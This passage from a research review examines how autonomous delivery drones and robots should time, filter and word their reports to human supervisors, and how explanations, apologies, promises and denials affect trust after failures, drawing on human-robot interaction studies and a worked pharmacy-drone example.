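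The participants also only watched. They couldn't refill the bin or move the tray, so the study didn't measure the main practical benefit of an early report, which is that it gives people time to help.

### Explaining before or after a car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, compared explanations before and after an action more directly. At the University of Michigan, 32 people each took four rides of six to eight minutes in a driving simulator. The car did all the driving, and on each ride it responded to three unexpected events. The rides differed in how it explained itself:

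- seven seconds before acting ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead");
- within a second after acting ("Rerouted. Identified road obstruction");
- not at all;
- by giving a reason and then asking for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?").

People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained itself before acting. The study did not find that explaining increases trust whatever the timing, because the average rating for the two rides with explanations and no request for permission did not differ significantly from the rating for the silent ride. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the rides. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compares the early explanation to phoning a friend to say you are running late, instead of apologising when you arrive (*How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, University of Michigan Robotics Institute).

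When participants ranked the four rides by trust, they put the car that asked permission about as high as the one that explained itself in advance, but they rated the car that asked as less intelligent. This may be because it asked about things it should have been able to decide for itself, such as how to handle unclear lane markings. The drone's question about the landing pad at Mill Lane is different because the supervisor can find out something the drone can't.

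The effect of timing is hard to judge from this experiment because each ride had different events. The car slowed down, rerouted and stopped for a police vehicle on the ride with early explanations, while it changed lanes twice and rerouted on the ride with late ones. A sudden lane change may reduce trust no matter when the explanation comes. The car also never failed, so the results apply better to justified deviations than to aborted missions.

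In a more recent study, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in a virtual-reality car. Each person took one set of rides in which the car announced every event immediately, and another in which it announced some events immediately, some 20 seconds later and the rest not at all. Two of the messages reported the same event in the same words in both sets and differed only in the delay. One reported that the drop-off point was blocked, while the passenger was watching a video, and the other reported a later arrival time, while the passenger was doing a counting task on a phone.

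| Average rating (1–7) | Blocked drop-off: immediately | Blocked drop-off: 20 seconds later | Later arrival: immediately | Later arrival: 20 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.05 | 5.00 | 4.17 | 5.20 |
| Interrupting | 4.34 | 2.51 | 4.02 | 2.56 |
| Useful | 5.10 | 4.78 | 3.98 | 4.22 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or wait | 4.73 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 4.88 |

People found the delayed messages more appropriate and felt they interrupted less. The differences in usefulness and trust were not significant. The delayed message about the arrival time came during a pause in the phone task, which probably helped. The video had no such pause, so it is less clear why waiting helped there.

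The comparison still isn't perfect, because passengers heard fewer messages overall on the rides with delays, and there is some evidence that this affected their ratings. The car announced an approaching emergency vehicle in the same words and at the same time on both sets of rides, but passengers found the announcement slightly more interrupting on the rides with delays (2.46 compared with 1.90). If hearing fewer messages also made the delayed messages seem more interrupting, their advantage would be larger than it appears.

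Du and colleagues found that earlier messages were better, while Hamid and colleagues found that later ones were better, but they studied different kinds of messages. Du and colleagues' early explanation prepared people for a movement they were about to feel. Hamid and colleagues delayed news that passengers could do nothing about for the moment. For a supervisor who can still save a delivery, waiting 20 seconds uses up part of the time available for a decision, and neither experiment measured the effect of losing that time.

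An early message must also leave people enough time to act on it. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer game in which 17 people took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the name of a colour. The researchers conclude that people need about three seconds for a very simple instruction. This is a minimum for messages such as "Stop!", and some people will need longer. Reading a report about a headwind and choosing between two landing places takes much longer.

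Late explanations are useful too. Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, studied 303 users of an AI system that was not a vehicle. According to Bairy and colleagues' summary, explanations given beforehand helped people anticipate bias, and explanations given afterwards helped them understand what had happened. Giving both led to better-calibrated trust. A drone's later report can correct its earlier one, for instance if the mechanic finds that the cargo door was loose after all. It may also include an apology, although the best time to apologize is a separate question.

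### Using surprise as the trigger

None of these experiments shows which events a vehicle should report. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that a vehicle should volunteer an explanation when its next action would otherwise surprise the person. When they saw simulated agents suddenly change course, they usually assumed a fault, but then found that the agent had a good reason.

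To predict surprise without a detailed model of what each person believes, Gervasio and colleagues assume that people share some common-sense expectations, for example that a vehicle will keep heading for the same target. They list seven situations in which a vehicle breaks such an expectation. The table gives examples of these for the pharmacy's drone.

| Why the action may surprise someone | How the vehicle can detect this | Example |
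|---|---|---|
| It differs from past behaviour | Compare the action with logs of similar situations | The drone turns back with 76% charge, although others carried on |
| The situation is rare | Check how often these conditions occur | It lands on a roof after hitting a bird |
| The person lacks information | Check whether the decision used data that only the vehicle has | It avoids a crane that only its camera has detected |
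| It goes against a preference | Compare the action with recorded preferences | It crosses a park it normally avoids, to escape strong wind |
| Another option was just as good | Compare the likely results of both options | It takes a new route that is no slower than the usual one |
| The plan has changed | Look for a large change in direction or target | It turns round over the river |
| The route is indirect | Compare its real destination with the one its direction suggests | It flies away from the customer to collect a second parcel |

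For the first row, suppose the company has logs of 500 similar flights, and drones with this much charge continued towards the customer in 490 of them. Turning back would then be unusual enough to explain. The company still has to decide how rare an action must be to need explaining, and which flights count as similar. If it compares only flights in strong headwinds, turning back may be normal.

Gervasio and colleagues tried other estimates. When software assigned a task to a vehicle that wasn't the best one for it, they used how much worse that vehicle was to decide whether to explain the choice. For software that learned its behaviour by trial and error, they looked for points where small changes to its path led to very different outcomes. A patent application that Myers and Gervasio filed in December 2018 describes a similar system, which models its own behaviour to identify actions that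 a user may not expect.

There is little evidence that this helps people. In 2017, four people tried to work out what a group of firefighting drones was doing, with and without pop-up explanations of some decisions. All four found the pop-ups useful. The published account doesn't include how often the seven situations matched what had surprised anyone.

Reporting only surprises also leaves out some important messages. A drone whose battery is running down exactly as forecast may still need somebody to clear a landing pad. Gervasio and colleagues treat requests for help as a separate kind of explanation, which a vehicle should be able to send even when everything is going as expected. A drone that looks only for changes in its own behaviour also can't detect when to answer "why not replan?", for instance after a storm warning.

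Silence can also be ambiguous. In *When2Talk*, the car sometimes didn't announce an event, such as a pedestrian crossing in full view. Passengers felt less interrupted, but rated these silences as less useful than announcements. Some liked not hearing about things they could already see, while others wondered whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. Passengers who started with more trust in automated vehicles were more comfortable with silence and delay. A small symbol on a screen could show passengers that the car has detected the pedestrian, without interrupting them.

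### What constant reporting costs

Suppose a supervisor oversees 30 drones and takes eight seconds to read each message. If each drone sends a message every two minutes, the supervisor receives 15 messages a minute, which take two minutes to read. If each drone instead sends one message an hour, reading them all takes four minutes of that hour. The supervisor then has time to phone a depot, and an urgent message arrives among fewer others.

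When one person has to watch several robots, objects the robots pass can go unreported, as happened in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in 2021. Teams had an hour to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins underground, and only one person per team could supervise the robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that came third. Its four robots passed near 25 objects. The team scored 18, reported one in the wrong place and never reported the other six.

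Workload contributed to the misses. One robot's camera feed showed an air vent that its software didn't recognise. The supervisor was busy with the other robots and didn't look at the feed for some time, even though the robot stood still for 33 seconds while sending pictures. The supervisor also missed a picture of a helmet because of workload. The information had arrived in both cases, but a live video feed needs constant attention, and nothing alerted the supervisor at the right moment. Storing the pictures helped near the end, when the supervisor looked through one robot's earlier images, found a helmet and scored the team's last point.

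Biggie and colleagues had tried to limit the workload by using only four robots. Their software also reported an object only after detecting it in several images, and only if it was far enough from objects already found. Each report included a picture so that the supervisor could quickly reject a false alarm. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes similar problems on the winning team. In the first two rounds, operators caused a significant share of the mistakes, partly because one person was controlling several robots from several computers. For the final, the team put everything on one computer.

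*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes another way to reduce the number of messages. Team CSIRO Data61 kept its detectors sensitive, so they produced many false alarms, but the robots tracked the location of each detection on board and sent far fewer candidates to the supervisor. Similarly, a delivery drone that detects the same headwind ten times should update one message instead of sending ten. If twelve drones meet the same wind, the supervisor needs one message about the wind and a list of the drones that need a decision.

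*Human-agent Explainability* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2020) tested the filtering of explanations from simulated delivery drones. The 27 participants, all students in technology subjects, watched drones deal with problems such as low batteries and damaged parcels. Eleven received no explanations, eight received every explanation, and eight received only those above a set priority. Each drone assigned priorities to its own explanations, and assistant software filtered them.

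People who received explanations gave their understanding a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who received none. The last scene had ten drones and 16 parcels, and people who had received every explanation were more likely than the filtered group to agree that it contained too many details (a median of 3.5 versus 2.5). But they were also more likely to think that watching the simulation once was enough to understand it, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

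The study therefore supports filtering to avoid overload, but not to improve understanding. The groups were very small, and nobody tested whether participants understood what the drones were doing. The priority threshold was also fixed. A supervisor of two drones may want more detail than a supervisor of thirty, so the threshold should depend on how busy the supervisor is. Whatever the filter removes should stay in the log, where people can find it later. One passenger in *When2Talk* was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

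### When the link is slow or broken

The time a message takes to arrive reduces the time a person has to answer it. Suppose a vehicle will act at time $t_{act}$ unless someone intervenes. A message takes $d_{up}$ to reach the supervisor, who needs $r$ to read it and choose, and the reply takes $d_{down}$ to reach the vehicle. The latest useful time to send a question is

$$t_{latest} = t_{act} - (d_{up} + r + d_{down}).$$

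The pharmacy's drone turns back at 11:39. If messages take five seconds each way and the supervisor needs 50 seconds to answer, the drone must send its question by 11:38. If a satellite link takes 40 seconds each way, the deadline is 11:36:50, and a question sent at 11:37 would be too late. Phoning Mill Lane could take four minutes, far longer than a preset hold before a failsafe. The report at 11:37 should therefore let the supervisor postpone the turn with one tap and then make the call.

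When there is no link, a vehicle may have to give up part of its mission to report. Biggie and colleagues' robots often explored beyond radio range and had to return to report their findings. The robots gave reporting more weight once they had three unreported objects or five minutes had passed since they found the first. This kept them from returning after every discovery or holding one back for too long. A submarine surveying a cable could use a similar rule for routine findings, but it should report a leak immediately.

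Late messages can also mislead. Suppose the drone loses its link at 11:37 and regains it at 11:41. If it sends its stored messages in order, the supervisor will first receive a question about a turn the drone has already made. The drone should send its current state first, delete questions that nobody can answer any more, and give the time of each event. The supervisor would then read "Turned back at 11:39 because no reply arrived".

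### Reporting at once or trying to fix the problem first

An early report is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose 20 out of 100 flights meet a headwind in the first kilometre that would ruin the plan if it lasted, but it lasts on only five of them. A drone that reports immediately would send 20 warnings, 15 of them false. If the wind drops within five minutes on 12 of those 15 flights, a drone that waits five minutes before reporting would send only eight warnings, five of them correct. Supervisors are more likely to act on warnings that are right five times in eight than on warnings that are right once in four.

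The drone can use those minutes to look for a solution, for example by flying lower, where the wind may be weaker. If this works, the supervisor doesn't need to act, and a log entry is enough. One participant in LeMasurier and colleagues' study noticed a lag before an early report but thought it made sense if the robot was trying to solve the problem itself. LeMasurier and colleagues leave open how long a robot should try.

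The drone can keep trying until $t_{latest}$, the latest time a message would still be useful, minus a margin for a slow reply. It must then ask for help whether or not it has finished. It should ask sooner if an attempt uses up energy or rules out other options. If someone could get hurt, it should not wait at all, because a false alarm about smoke is much less serious than a late warning. If the vehicle has visibly stopped, it should immediately send a short status report such as "Trying another route", so people don't have to guess whether it has broken down.

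### A schedule for one failing delivery

The table applies these rules to the pharmacy's drone on the morning of the headwind. Only the question at 11:37 makes a sound on the supervisor's computer. The message at 11:39 replaces the question on the screen, because by then the dispatcher has more to do than the supervisor.

| Time | What happens | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | The drone takes off | Supervisor's screen | Drone 14 has left with parcel 4417. The energy check is running. Expected delivery: 11:43. |
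| 11:32 | The forecast for landing falls from 168 Wh to 48 Wh if the wind lasts | Log only | Energy use is 28 Wh/km instead of 18. Trying a lower height. |
| 11:34 | Flying lower hasn't helped, but the wind may still drop | Supervisor's screen | Headwind. Drone 14 may need to land at Mill Lane. |
| 11:37 | The wind has lasted | Supervisor, with a sound | Drone 14 cannot deliver and get home with its reserve because of a headwind. It will turn back at 11:39 unless you postpone this. It could deliver and land at Mill Lane. Is the pad free? |
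| 11:39 | Nobody has replied, so the drone turns back | Supervisor's screen | No reply received. Drone 14 is returning to base and should arrive at 11:45. |
| 11:39 | The parcel needs another vehicle | Dispatcher, with a sound | Parcel 4417 (1.2 kg) will be at base at 11:45. It is due 12 km away at noon. Please send it by road, because another drone of this type would meet the same headwind. |
| 11:42 | A van driver accepts the job | Customer | Strong wind has delayed your parcel. It should now arrive at about 12:25. |
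| 11:45 | The drone lands with about 361 Wh | Supervisor's screen | Drone 14 has landed. Parcel 4417 is ready for the van. |
| Later | Someone asks why the drone turned back | The person who asked | The readings, the options the drone considered and the reason it rejected each one |

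## Can a report restore trust after a failure?

On the afternoon after the headwind, another customer 12 km away orders medicine, and the supervisor has to choose between drone 14 and a van, based partly on how much they still trust the drone. A message sent before a failure can limit the loss of trust, and one sent afterwards can restore some of it. Only the later message is trust repair, which means anything a vehicle says or does to recover trust after an event that lowered it.

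Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested both kinds of message on 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Everyone watched videos of two house searches, each with a different small drone scouting ahead. Halfway through each search, the drone reported that the way was clear, and the viewer then came across a thief or a smoking bomb. Only one of the two drones gave a level of certainty, such as 70%, with its advice. Afterwards, half the participants heard the drone blame a faulty camera and apologise, while the other half heard nothing.

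The civilians trusted the two drones about equally before the bad advice. Just after it, trust was 0.43 points higher on a 6-point scale in the drone that had said how certain it was than in the other. Trust then rose by 0.80 points among people who heard the apology and by 0.34 among people who didn't. So some trust returns without any message, perhaps because nothing else goes wrong for a while. If everybody in an experiment gets a repair message, researchers can't separate this recovery from the effect of the message.

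Neither effect was significant among the soldiers. A few explained that people in the military will admit "I was wrong" but seldom say "I am sorry". That may explain the result, but a group this small could also miss a modest effect.

Drone 14 could have limited the loss at 11:30 by adding to its departure message that it had, for instance, an 85% chance of delivering by noon in the forecast wind.

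### Explanation, apology, promise and denial

Researchers mostly compare four ways to repair trust. The examples in the table come from a 2021 experiment in which 164 people checked the work of a simulated robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof: Can we trust them again?* describes the experiment. The last column adds what must be true for each message to be honest.

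| Repair | What it does | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gives the cause | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The cause is the real one |
| Apology | Expresses regret and often accepts blame | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The robot or its operator was responsible, if the apology accepts blame |
| Promise | Commits to doing better | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Somebody can prevent the failure from happening again |
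| Denial | Rejects blame | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | The cause lay elsewhere |

Real messages often combine these. An explanation that blames a headwind also works as a denial, because it puts the cause outside the drone.

### Inferring trust from who does the driving

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, used a computer game about delivering medicine in a hospital to compare ways a robot can try to repair trust. They analysed the choices of 16 people recruited online, who each made 60 deliveries. For each delivery, the participant either sent a robot alone or drove it by remote control, and then did a counting task. Robots sent alone succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

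Nobody can observe trust directly, so the researchers inferred it from these choices. Their model assumes that a person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and that this hidden state affects whether the person sends the robot alone. They used software to fit the model to everyone's choices, which gave estimates of how likely people are to send the robot alone in each state and how likely an event, such as a failure followed by an apology, is to move them from one state to the other.

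According to the fitted model, people with high trust always sent the robot alone when it had one room to visit, and did so 91% of the time when it had several. People with low trust sent it alone about half the time (51% and 46%). A person who drives the robot to a single room must therefore have low trust, but sending it alone once proves little. If high and low trust are equally likely to begin with, the chance of high trust after one such choice is

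$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.51} \approx 66\%,$$

and after three in a row it is $1/(1 + 0.51^3) \approx 88\%$, provided trust didn't change in between. The model's estimates also rose with the trust ratings that participants gave after each delivery, which suggests that the hidden state does represent something like trust.

| Outcome and message | Example | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
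|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, denial | "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, short explanation | "I had a power problem and had to recharge sooner than planned." | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | A new power-saving mode misjudged the power needed, and a fix is under way | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology with promise | "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | 67% | 4% |
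| Success, no message | – | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring low trust. But a single successful delivery was twice as likely to restore trust as the long explanation. Each success had a 21% chance of restoring trust, so the chance that three in a row restore it is $1 - 0.79^3$, or about 51%.

The long explanations also reported that staff had fixed the fault or were fixing it, so their advantage may come from that news rather than the extra detail. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four is better than no message. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, so a promise from one robot didn't apply to the next, which may be why promising achieved so little. With only 16 people, differences such as 88% against 83% could easily be due to chance.

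Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using a denial to hide a fault, but see no ethical problem with a true denial. Denials fared worse in an experiment with repeated failures summarised in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), where they were consistently the least effective repair. Participants in the Michigan box-loading task were checking the boxes and could see that the robot had picked the wrong one, whereas those in the hospital game couldn't know whether anyone had been in the room. People may accept a denial mainly when they can't check it, so a drone's report that attributes a failure to wind should include its airspeed and ground-speed readings.

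### When a robot puts someone else first

A vehicle can also lose trust by doing something sensible that its user didn't want. Webb, Huang and colleagues, in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. The player could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot refused to come because it was helping another character leave the building, but the player couldn't see it doing this. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come yet, followed by the reason: "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was identical.

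Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation only slightly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered faster. Over the next four ratings, each taken after the players had put out a fire, trust rose by an average of 0.8 points per rating with the explanation and 0.5 without it. A single measurement just after the refusal would have understated the explanation's benefit.

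In the 2024 resupply study by Kox and colleagues, an explanation prevented even the initial drop in trust, perhaps because that robot hadn't refused a direct request.

The evidence for full recovery is weaker than the 98% suggests. Players also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. On its 100-point scale, trust fell by 6.4 points in the "I'm busy" group and 5.8 points in the explanation group. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is rather rude, so some of the difference between the groups may come from politeness. Both groups also saw the robot come back and help, and an explanation might have achieved much less without that.

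### Harm caused by an error or by a choice

The firefighting robot's refusal harmed nobody, but *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a partner exposes someone to danger, either by mistake or on purpose. In a simulated military environment, 44 students each followed a guide through two areas that might contain explosives. The guide was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone.

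The guide then explained that it had made an error in one mission ("My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive") and had deliberately taken the quickest route in the other because they were losing time. Both explanations included "I know this exposed you to danger". Participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
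|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and perceived ability partly recovered. After the choice explanation, ability partly recovered, integrity barely changed and benevolence fell further. The results were similar for the human and the robot, perhaps because both were characters on a screen. Every participant received an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, but that can't explain why the two explanations had different effects.

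Surprisingly, admitting to a weak sensor raised ratings of ability. Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The error explanation also admitted fault directly ("I failed to advise you correctly"), which makes it close to an apology.

For the pharmacy, this means that a drone that misread its battery and a drone that abandoned a delivery need different reports. The first might send the supervisor this:

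> Drone 14 turned back because its battery gauge read 30% when the battery held about 70%. A loose plug caused the false reading, and a technician has replaced it. The gauge has read correctly on two test flights since then.

The supervisor's main doubt is about the drone's ability, and the test flights address it. If the drone instead left to deliver a defibrillator, the customer's doubt is about whose interests it serves:

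> The drone carrying your medicine left to help in a medical emergency. Our policy puts emergencies first. A van will bring your medicine by 12:40. If you can't wait that long, please call us now.

The customer may still be annoyed, but knows who set the priority and what to do next.

People forgive errors more readily than choices, so an operator has a reason to disguise a choice as an error. For example, a company that abandons one delivery to serve a higher-paying customer would look better if it blamed the battery. The customer whose delivery was abandoned would then trust the company too much.

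A report can sometimes repair trust even when the failure was a choice. In the firefighting game, players who learned that the robot had gone to help someone then rated its integrity higher. Helping someone was a better reason than saving time, and the robot hadn't put the player in danger to do it.

Research on people suggests that the best way to repair trust depends on the kind of failure, but this doesn't hold consistently for robots. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology worked better than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) made a similar comparison with 82 people and a robot that broke a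 promise in a game. Kox and colleagues note that some robot studies have found the same pattern as the human research and others have found the opposite.

### What happens after another failure

A repair that works once may not work again. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* summarises an experiment in which no repair fully restored ratings of the robot's ability or integrity after three failures, and apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well. Webb and colleagues suggest that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* says that people may work around the robot as a result, and so never see whether it has improved.

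Tabatabaei and colleagues, whose puzzle-solving robot made three deliberate mistakes, also tested whether it matters if the mistakes are all alike. The robot repeated the same mistake for 18 people and made three different ones for 36. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first mistake. After that, trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups, or between the second and third mistakes. People rated the robot as less intelligent after a second mistake that differed from the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third mistake.

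One plausible explanation for this small effect is that people may blame a repeated mistake on one faulty part, but see varied mistakes as a sign that the whole robot is unreliable. This supports including related past failures in a fleet's reports. A supervisor who reads "third low-battery return this week, all from the same battery" knows to check that battery, which three separate apologies wouldn't make clear.

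The robot's reaction to one mistake also affected how much people trusted it after the next. When it said nothing, some people were unsure what to do, or whether they had made the mistake themselves. Ignoring a visible failure can therefore still lower people's trust in the robot when the next one happens.

*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) tested promises in an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its behaviour. Trust fell significantly more when the robot broke a promise than when it had only given a general apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Karli and colleagues in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. A promise can therefore help at first but do more damage than a general apology if the robot fails again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for choosing how to repair trust, treats broken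 promises as a liability and argues that the choice should take past failures into account.

A vehicle should therefore consider how likely it is to fail again before promising that it won't. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time has a 76% chance of failing at least once in its next five deliveries ($1 - 0.75^5$), so "it won't happen again" will probably be false. Drone 14 can't promise that there will be no headwind, but its operator could promise that the drone will check the latest wind forecast before accepting any trip longer than 10 km, because the operator controls that.

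### Whether to apologise at once or later

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested the timing of a robot's attempts to repair trust in a simulated office. A robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or find their own way, for example by following a sign to a marked exit about equally far away. The analysis covered 319 people recruited online.

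When the robot had taken people directly to the meeting room, 71% followed it during the fire, compared with 24% when it had taken a roundabout route. An apology or promise given on arrival at the meeting room didn't significantly raise the 24% figure. The same messages given during the fire, as people were choosing an exit, raised it to about the level of the robot that had made no mistake. However, when early and late messages were compared directly, only the promise worked significantly better late.

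In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the experiment and found a larger gap, with 23% following the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. They also tried to explain the gap.

| Version of the experiment | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 70% |
| Less time between the early message and the fire | 33% | 58% |
| Late message visible for only 3 seconds | – | 53% |
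| No fire | 42% | 50% |

Shortening the interval narrowed the gap, which would make sense if people gradually forget both the mistake and the apology, but neither change was significant. Without a fire, timing made no significant difference. Both experiments also excluded everyone who couldn't recall the robot's message, including 234 of 558 people in the second. The results therefore don't apply to people who barely noticed the message, who may include busy supervisors.

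Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait until the next decision to address its mistake. That timing suits an apology, but people need the failure report immediately so that they can save the parcel or recover the drone. So Drone 14 could report its loose plug when it lands, and the dispatch software could mention the fault again, with the result of the repair, when the supervisor next considers the drone for a job.

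### Restoring trust that a vehicle doesn't deserve

One objection to all these repairs is that they change people's opinion of a vehicle without changing the vehicle. During the simulated fire, Robinette and colleagues also tested the message "This exit is closer." It restored trust too, even though the two exits were about equally far away, and none of the participants tried to check the claim.

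The scoring of the hospital game raises the same problem. A delivery by a robot sent alone earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, so at a 75% success rate it was worth an average of

$$0.75 \times 50 - 0.25 \times 100 = 12.5 \text{ points}.$$

Driving the robot by remote control always earned 30 points. Participants who wanted the most points should have sent the robot alone only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. By that standard, their trust was too high whenever they relied on the robot, and the denial was the most harmful message because it preserved that trust best. They may have been willing to give up points to avoid the work of driving, but a hospital would not want staff to accept more failures with medicine to avoid that work.

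An apology may not do much to inflate trust in a robot's competence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a real four-legged robot that brought foam bricks to 30 students. Trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 when the robot failed, and rose to 65.6 after it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered completely, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The students seem to have credited the robot's manners without concluding that it had become much better at deliveries. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so even the small rise in competence ratings may have had another cause.

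An attempt to repair trust should aim for calibrated trust, which may be lower than the level before the failure. Suppose a supervisor believes that a drone completes 99% of its deliveries, when the true figure is 90%. After a failure, the supervisor's estimate drops to 80%. An accurate report should raise it to 90%. A message that restores it to 99% would make the supervisor overestimate the drone again.

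If the fault is temporary and someone has fixed it, the report should include the evidence, and trust can reasonably recover. If the fault will last, a truthful report should lower trust, and it should be specific about where. A battery that once held 600 Wh may now hold only 480. With a reserve of 120 Wh and 18 Wh/km in each direction, the drone's range in calm weather has shrunk from 13.3 km to 10 km:

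> Drone 14 turned back because its battery is worn and holds 480 Wh instead of 600. In calm weather, it can now serve customers up to 10 km away. Please give it only shorter trips until it has a new battery.

A supervisor who reads this should stop sending the drone to customers 12 km away, but has no reason to trust it less with customers 5 km away. An apology and a promise to do better might have persuaded the supervisor to try the longer trip again.

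## Do reports help people correct the vehicle?

A supervisor who trusts drone 14 as much as its reliability warrants can still make the wrong correction. Suppose the drone turns back and reports a low battery. The supervisor could order a new battery, tell the drone to carry on, accept a smaller reserve, or point out that the gauge is faulty. Each correction is right in some circumstances and requires different information.

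| Correction | Example | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the physical cause | Replace a worn battery | What failed, where the vehicle is and which remedy would work |
| Override the decision | Order the drone to deliver anyway | What it will do next, what else it could do, and how long there is to choose |
| Change the goal or its limits | Accept delivery at 12:20 | Which limit ruled out the plan, by how much, and what a looser limit would allow |
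| Correct a false belief | Tell the drone that the pad at Mill Lane is free | What the vehicle believes and on what evidence |

A supervisor who chooses the wrong row may not fix the problem. For example, if the gauge is faulty and the supervisor only overrides the return, the drone still registers its battery as nearly empty.

### Diagnosing a fault and choosing the remedy

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations help non-experts find a fault and choose how to fix it. Seventy participants recruited online watched a simulated robot fail to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. Some of the six causes were visible, such as one object hiding another, but others were hardware or software faults that participants could not see.

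All participants first tried to diagnose six failures without help. They then tried twelve more, this time in five groups. One group still got no explanation, while the other four read about the failed action alone, the action with its context, the action with its history, or the action with both. Robb and colleagues later tested the same combinations.

Das and colleagues compared how much people improved between the two rounds. People whose explanations included context improved more at diagnosis than those who got no explanation (p = 0.001) or an explanation without context (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than people with no explanation (p = 0.007), but not significantly more than people whose explanations lacked context. The evidence that context helps people diagnose the fault is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them choose the remedy.

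When the fault wasn't visible, people given an explanation with both context and history were better at diagnosing it than people given no explanation (p = 0.002). They were also better at identifying the remedy, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.044). A drone supervisor usually can't see the fault either. But each group had only 13 to 15 people, and they learned their score after every failure, which a supervisor wouldn't.

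In a second experiment, with 41 people, software wrote the explanations from the robot's data. These explanations helped people diagnose the problem about as much as handwritten ones did, but their benefit for choosing the remedy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). The researchers had trained ten versions of the software, which gave the right explanation about 82% of the time on average, and tested only the best one on people.

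Later work with a real robot found that more explanation doesn't always help. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people at a Swedish university worked with a robot to fill a shelf. Over four rounds, the robot failed on 9 of 16 objects and asked for help each time. The table shows how often people solved the problem.

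| Failure | Failed action only | Cause added | Cause and last successful step added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not pick up the object (third round) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Could not carry it (first round) | 82% | 55% | 97% |
| Could not place it (third round) | 18% | 45% | 73% |

People could see for themselves how to help a robot that couldn't grip something. Oddly, adding the cause seems to have made people worse at solving the carrying failures. However, only 11 people heard that version in the first round, and by the third round all of them succeeded.

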